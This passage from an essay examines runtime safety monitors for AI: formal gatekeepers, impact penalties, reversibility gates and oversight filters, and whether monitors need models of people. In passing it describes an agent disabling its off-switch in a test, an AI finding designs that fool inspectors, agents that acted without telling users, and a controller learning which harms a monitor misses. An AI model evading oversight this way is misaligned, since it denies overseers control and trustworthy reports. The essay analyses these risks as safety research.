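The specification also needs to define harm carefully. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the controller did nothing during this shortage, the 40 breathing machines would stop anyway. The three-hour cut would therefore not count as harm, even though the controller could have kept the machines running. A better test would compare the controller's actions with what today's operators would have done.

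### A proof about a model is not a proof about the world

A correct proof that no outage exceeds 90 minutes does not guarantee that every machine will keep running if one of the 40 batteries is old and lasts only 70 minutes. Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argued that sciences such as biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules from which to derive guarantees. Even with such rules, he wrote, it would be very hard to gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

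Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Zheng and colleagues add that the link between what sensors detect and the concepts in a formal model is often incomplete in open environments. They advise engineers not to treat such a model as unquestionable truth.

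One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty the designers know about. It would cover the old battery if they had allowed for a range of battery lives, but not if nobody had thought of breathing machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit, which is the lowest kind of world model in the table.

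They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies, because a regulator or a patients' group could read "every battery lasts two hours" and object to it, but could hardly find the same assumption inside a trained network. The resulting guarantee may still not be strong enough for the most dangerous systems.

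The proposals also include practical ways to limit the problem, such as restricting the task. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs no model of the human body, but it does not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

Another approach is to make the models deliberately cautious. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists funded theory teams working on models that include everything the real system could do, and on certificates that a computer can check efficiently. The cautious assumptions about the grid follow the same principle.

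Another reply is that people can check a world model even when they cannot understand the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an expert could audit the rules and use a verifier to check the program. But the rules of chess are complete and universally agreed on, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for how a household behaves in a power cut.

### From gatekeepers to secure software

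*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on the programme's applications. That November, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would arrive without special funding, and that ARIA probably would not have found a suitable applicant anyway.

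ARIA also dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and supply chains. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original strategy had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, an assumption that proved false. Existing projects could finish, but new applications would focus on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

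In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs that people can rely on. The £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to the tools for this work. The plan still lists grids and medical devices as later possibilities and describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

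ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper in operation or any results from a controller running under a guarantee. The application it describes in most detail is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies on products. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

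ARIA's stated reasons for the change of aim concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers are impossible. But it leaves the hardest part of the idea untested. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Software is unusually well suited to formal proof because the world model can consist largely of a program's possible inputs and an attacker's abilities. Even there, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Success in these projects could make proofs much easier to produce, but proving that a firewall blocks the right messages doesn't require a model of people's needs, such as who depends on a breathing machine.

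## What the monitors know about people, and what general-purpose AI would require

The table orders the monitors in the eight cases by how much information they have about people, from programs with none to filters that would estimate what somebody believes and needs. The artificial pancreas has its own row because the system it controls is a patient's body.

| Knowledge of people | Monitor | Measures | Assumes | Counts as harm | Fallback's effect on people |
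|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simplex for pendulums and rovers | Nothing | Nobody is in the way | The plant leaves its limits | None considered |
| None | Rules and shields for tool calls | Whether somebody has confirmed | A confirmation doesn't depend on which model asks | Forbidden calls, listed irreversible states | Can leave a task half done |
| Bodies | Artificial pancreas | Glucose and insulin | No meals, exercise or illness | Low glucose only | Stops the insulin |
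| Bodies | Shields for robot arms | Positions of body parts | No body part exceeds 1.6 or 2 m/s | Contact above a set speed or energy | Stops, but may keep pressing on a trapped person |
| Bounded behaviour | Auto GCAS | Nothing directly | An alert pilot would already have pulled up | Hitting the ground, harm from the recovery | Pulls up at 5 g |
| Bounded behaviour | Shields in reinforcement learning | Positions of other agents, if anything | Others make only the moves in the model | Breaking a written rule | Substitutes an allowed action |
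| Bounded behaviour | RSS for cars | Position and speed | Others brake and move within "reasonable" limits | Collisions for which the car is responsible | Brakes |
| Behaviour and some needs | Proposed gatekeepers | Whatever the world model includes | Any action on a list | Whatever the specification forbids | A backup takes over, and might cut off a district |
| Beliefs and needs | Filters for conversation | Estimated beliefs, intentions and attachment | Only "allowable" actions | Needs that the AI judges to be violated | Changes the message, which may hurt or steer the user |

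Every monitor in the table relies on some assumption about people, even if it measures nothing about them. Auto GCAS has no sensor on the pilot, but its timing comes from a study of when pilots choose to pull up.

The failure set gets harder to define further down the table. Anyone can measure how close a rover came to an obstacle. The standards writers for robot arms had to decide how many workers may feel pain. The designers of a conversation filter would have to decide when a bad investment counts as financial ruin rather than somebody's own choice.

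The monitor also gets harder to verify. The pendulum's monitor does a few multiplications, while a filter uses a neural network to estimate a user's state of mind. Safe fallbacks are harder to find too. A rover can nearly always brake, but in the Cruise crash a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk dragged a pedestrian along the street. For companion chatbots, nobody knows of a reply that is safe for every lonely user.

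### The case for leaving people out

One response is to keep human models out of AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant, who both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" more narrowly than the table does, to mean models learned from what people say, do or approve of, and models that imitate how people think. A maximum walking speed would hardly count. They were writing about the design of artificial general intelligence as a whole, but most of their reasons also apply to a monitor near the bottom of the table.

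Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about losing independent checks. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. Their approval is fairly good evidence that the design works if the AI has no model of them, but an AI that does model them may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this second case to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

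As an invented example, suppose one design in ten is good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors lets it get 60% of the bad designs approved, only one approved design in seven is good. A monitor that predicts what people would approve of has a similar weakness, because people who review its decisions will tend to overlook the mistakes it copied from them.

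Human models also make bugs more dangerous. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the toy example of an objective with the wrong sign. An AI that tries to solve as few puzzles as possible is useless, but one that tries to satisfy human preferences as little as possible could be catastrophic. A conversation filter could fail this way, because its fallback picks the message with the highest predicted safety. With the sign reversed, it would pick the message most likely to hurt the user, and a better model of her would make it better at finding that message.

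A third concern is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such a mind "mind crime". The concern would be greatest for a worst-case filter, which looks for the most harmful reactions before every message. If its simulated people could suffer, it would repeatedly simulate their injury and humiliation. Nothing about the monitors in the table suggests that their models of people can suffer. The companionship filter, for example, represents a user as probabilities over five stages of attachment.

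Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive. They acknowledge that an AI without human models may be hard to use well, because which results are useful depends on what people want. Avoiding human models can also weaken oversight. People who judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results inevitably teach it something about what they find convincing. Developers who gave up that feedback to keep the AI ignorant of people would be less likely to catch faulty reasoning.

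### Limits on irreversible change

A monitor without human models needs some other way to recognise harm. One proposal is to limit how much the AI changes its environment, regardless of who is affected. Researchers first developed such limits as penalties in reinforcement learning, but a monitor could measure the same change and check it against a threshold.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot whose shortest route across a room goes through a vase. Nobody told it that vases matter. Their penalty, called relative reachability, compares the present state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing:

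penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can still get to state s and 0 if it can't. Ignoring the robot's position, a room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. The robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

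The choice of baseline affects how the robot treats people. If the baseline is the state in which the robot started, any irreversible event counts against it, even one it didn't cause, so in one test the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and follow both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

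Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities instead of lost states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|,

where Q is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal. The extra goals can be random. Five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a small grid world, probably because breaking things gets in the way of many different goals at once.

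One version failed a test in which an off-switch ended the run unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, Q is 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so Q is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, which is only 1, even though the agent has avoided being turned off. Comparing with an actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250, but the agent needs a model that looks several steps ahead to make that comparison.

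Both methods can catch damage that nobody listed, such as a broken vase or a crate stuck in a corner. They miss harm that leaves no lasting trace in the state, such as pain or fright. Relative reachability also doesn't weigh harms by importance. If a broken vase and a permanently injured leg are each a single yes-or-no fact, it penalizes them equally, because each rules out half of the states. The experiments used worlds of a few squares, where the program could represent everything that might change.

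### Undoing a tool call

For tool-using agents, a monitor can check whether anyone could undo a call. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the one an agent proposes. Each reversing step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence's score is the lowest of these. The gate blocks the proposed call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the rule's author treats a cancellation fee as a 30% loss, a booking that the customer can cancel only for a fee scores at most 0.7, so the gate blocks it.

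On simulated airline tasks, the gate raised the average task score of four of six language models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks it often lowered scores, and one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A plausible reason, which Kang and colleagues did not establish, is that retail customers often want things that are hard to reverse. The gate's own score measures how recoverable an action is and doesn't account for whether the customer asked for it.

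Reversibility itself turns out to depend on people. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- a complete record of that state exists
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore it without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

The last condition is about what somebody knows, so deleting a message that people have already read doesn't meet it. When Sufi, with an AI's help, rated 148 tools for reversibility, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft list, partly because the two rested on different assumptions about what outsiders might observe.

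A reversible action can also do harm. Suppose an agent wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit and restores it with back pay three weeks later. The database is now correct, but she may have lost her flat. A reversibility check would have allowed the suspension, although it would have flagged deleting her file.

Treating reversible actions as safe may also encourage more of them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents with tools that showed only part of the relevant information. In one setting, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another setting, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

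### Permissions, restricted domains and questions

Permissions are easier to check. Some monitors grant each tool call only the privileges it needs, an approach that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses. This stops an agent from opening another customer's file, but not from emailing a man's diagnosis to his employer if the employer is among the contacts it may email. The tool and the address are both permitted, and the harm comes from the employer learning the diagnosis.

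Designers can also restrict the AI to a field that hardly involves people, such as proving theorems. An AI that can output only proofs will never give a teenager dangerous advice about dieting. But many tasks that look technical do involve people, and *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that the transit system is one of them. An AI limited to routes, vehicles and costs might meet every constraint and still cancel the night bus that takes cleaners to work at the hospital.

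A monitor doesn't need a model of people to ask a person, and the owner of a bank account can recognise a payment she never wanted. To measure how often an agent would have to ask, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that requires the agent to ask before making hard-to-reverse calls and before sending anything out after reading data. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could tie to a particular call. It would also have required 1,904 questions in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 157 per 100 runs. Nobody answered the questions, so the replay can't show how carefully people would have read them.

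The person who answers may also be the wrong one to ask. If a landlord's agent asks the landlord whether to send a threatening letter to a tenant, the landlord may well say yes. The agent also has to recognize when it needs to ask. In tests where a request could refer to more than one contact, as with the two Bobs, none of the trained agents in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask which contact the user meant.

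### Harms that depend on what somebody believes

The opposing position is that a monitor has to model people, because some harms consist entirely of an effect on a person. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's agent whether a car has been in an accident, and the agent replies, "It passed its inspection in March." The statement is true, the agent has permission to send it, and it changes no record. But if the car was in an accident, the reply is deceptive, because the buyer will probably conclude that it wasn't. A monitor can detect the deception only if it can predict her conclusion.

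Whether a remark is coercive or advice is bad can also depend on who is speaking and who is listening. "I know where your daughter goes to school" is an ordinary remark from a neighbour and a threat from a debt collector. "Take two tablets" is good advice for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone who took the maximum dose an hour ago. As with the two payments to Bob, a monitor that reads only the words cannot distinguish these cases.

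Designers can sometimes change the procedure so that the monitor doesn't need to predict what a person will believe. For example, a rule that the dealer's agent must attach the accident record to every answer about a car's history would protect the buyer. This works when someone has foreseen the deception and the relevant facts are in a database. But a general-purpose AI talks about too many subjects for anyone to write such a rule for each.

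When researchers applied the idea of impact limits to language models, judgements about people came back in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the extra goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models that score each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

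U − λ × (sum over the overseers of |score of this action − score of a safe default|),

where U is the agent's own rating. The weight λ rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles near a target.

One of their tests used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a benchmark whose labels cover lying, stealing and betrayal. The five overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

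| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The overseers more than halved the violation rate at the tightest target, so even crude judgements about honesty and harm are useful. But the method only controls a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also has to find out after each step whether the action did harm. In the game, a program can judge this at once, but a deceived car buyer may not discover the accident for years. The penalty also treats improvements as deviations, so the agent is penalised for acting much more honestly than the default.

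### A narrow model in a separate monitor

A compromise would put a narrow model of people in the monitor and none in the primary controller. The monitor could then recognise certain harms, while the primary controller would lack the knowledge to exploit people. Designers could also limit the monitor's output to yes or no, which would leave it few ways to manipulate anyone.

Robot arms come close to this arrangement. The shield has a model of how fast a body can move, and the safety proof doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. A narrow model is enough here because an arm can injure people only by touching them. A chatbot can hurt people in many more ways, and a monitor that models only financial harm would let through a message that ends a friendship. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model people very well or not at all.

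It would also be difficult to keep the primary controller ignorant of people. A language model learns a great deal about them from their writing before anyone attaches a monitor to it. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training an AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which might suit a system for engineering or physics. But an AI that has never encountered human language couldn't do most of what people now use general-purpose AI for.

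Even a controller that starts out knowing nothing about people can learn about them from the monitor. Phan and colleagues' neural controllers improved because they trained on the monitor's rejections. If a monitor rejects messages that would frighten people, a controller trained on those rejections will learn what frightens people. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, though a monitor that gives reasons reveals more. At that rate, 100,000 yes-or-no answers carry no more than about 12 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 2,000-word text. That is far too little for a full account of human psychology, but it could be enough to learn which harmful actions the monitor fails to reject.

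Developers can cause the same problem without any such training if they keep revising an AI until its outputs pass inspection, because they may select a version that fools the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure on an AI that models the inspectors directly, because selection acts only once per revision.

Today's general-purpose systems would therefore reverse the compromise by giving the primary controller the broad human model and the monitor the narrow one. The theorem for human–AI safety filters would still hold for any controller, but it covers only the harms that the monitor can represent. A capable controller under pressure to get a result could, intentionally or not, find messages that cause other harms.

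### Where checking stays simpler than acting

Simplex depends on checking being simpler than acting. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is generally true of machines because engineers who verify a monitor can ignore the primary controller's performance goals, which may be complicated.

This helps only where safety is simpler than performance, as it was for the car and the wall. An AI that advises a woman about a loan has to predict how the loan will affect her finances, and so does a monitor that blocks ruinous advice.

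The monitor's task is still somewhat easier than choosing a loan, because it doesn't have to find the best one. It can also use a cautious rule, such as rejecting any loan with repayments above a third of the borrower's income. The monitor can then do arithmetic instead of judging how the loan would affect her life, but it will also reject some loans that would have helped her, including one that would have saved her business.

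The text-adventure experiment shows how the advantage can shrink. At each step the agent rated about five actions, while the five overseers together produced about 25 ratings. The overseers ran on a smaller model than the agent, which supports the hope that weak systems can restrain strong ones. But Overman and Bayati used the agent's own model, in separate calls, to detect violations and choose the safe default. The calibration therefore depended on a part of the check that was as sophisticated as the agent.

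For a general-purpose AI, the answer varies by task.

| Task | What the monitor has to check | Is checking simpler? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem, or writing software to a formal specification | Each step of a proof | Yes, if the specification is right |
| Changing a booking | Price, dates and eligibility in a database | Yes, if the customer's request is clear |
| Moving a machine near people | Distance, speed and force | Yes for injury, no for fear |
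| Designing a bus network | Cost and capacity, and who loses a service | Only for cost and capacity |
| Advising on health or money | What happens if this person follows the advice | Only where a cautious rule does little harm |
| Negotiating, persuading or consoling | What the other person will believe and do | Usually not |

In the upper rows, people have already turned the relevant human needs into something a program can check against, such as a specification, a fare rule or a force limit. In the lower rows, the monitor must infer those needs during the conversation, from the same evidence the primary controller has and often with a weaker model.

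The fallback has the same difficulty. An AI that proves theorems can stop without hurting anyone, but an AI that is consoling someone in distress could hurt them by stopping abruptly. It has to choose what to say before it stops, and the monitor couldn't check that kind of choice.

Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, but that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed. That confidence can be very low for a pendulum, but for an AI that negotiates or consoles, most of it would have to come from training and testing the primary controller.
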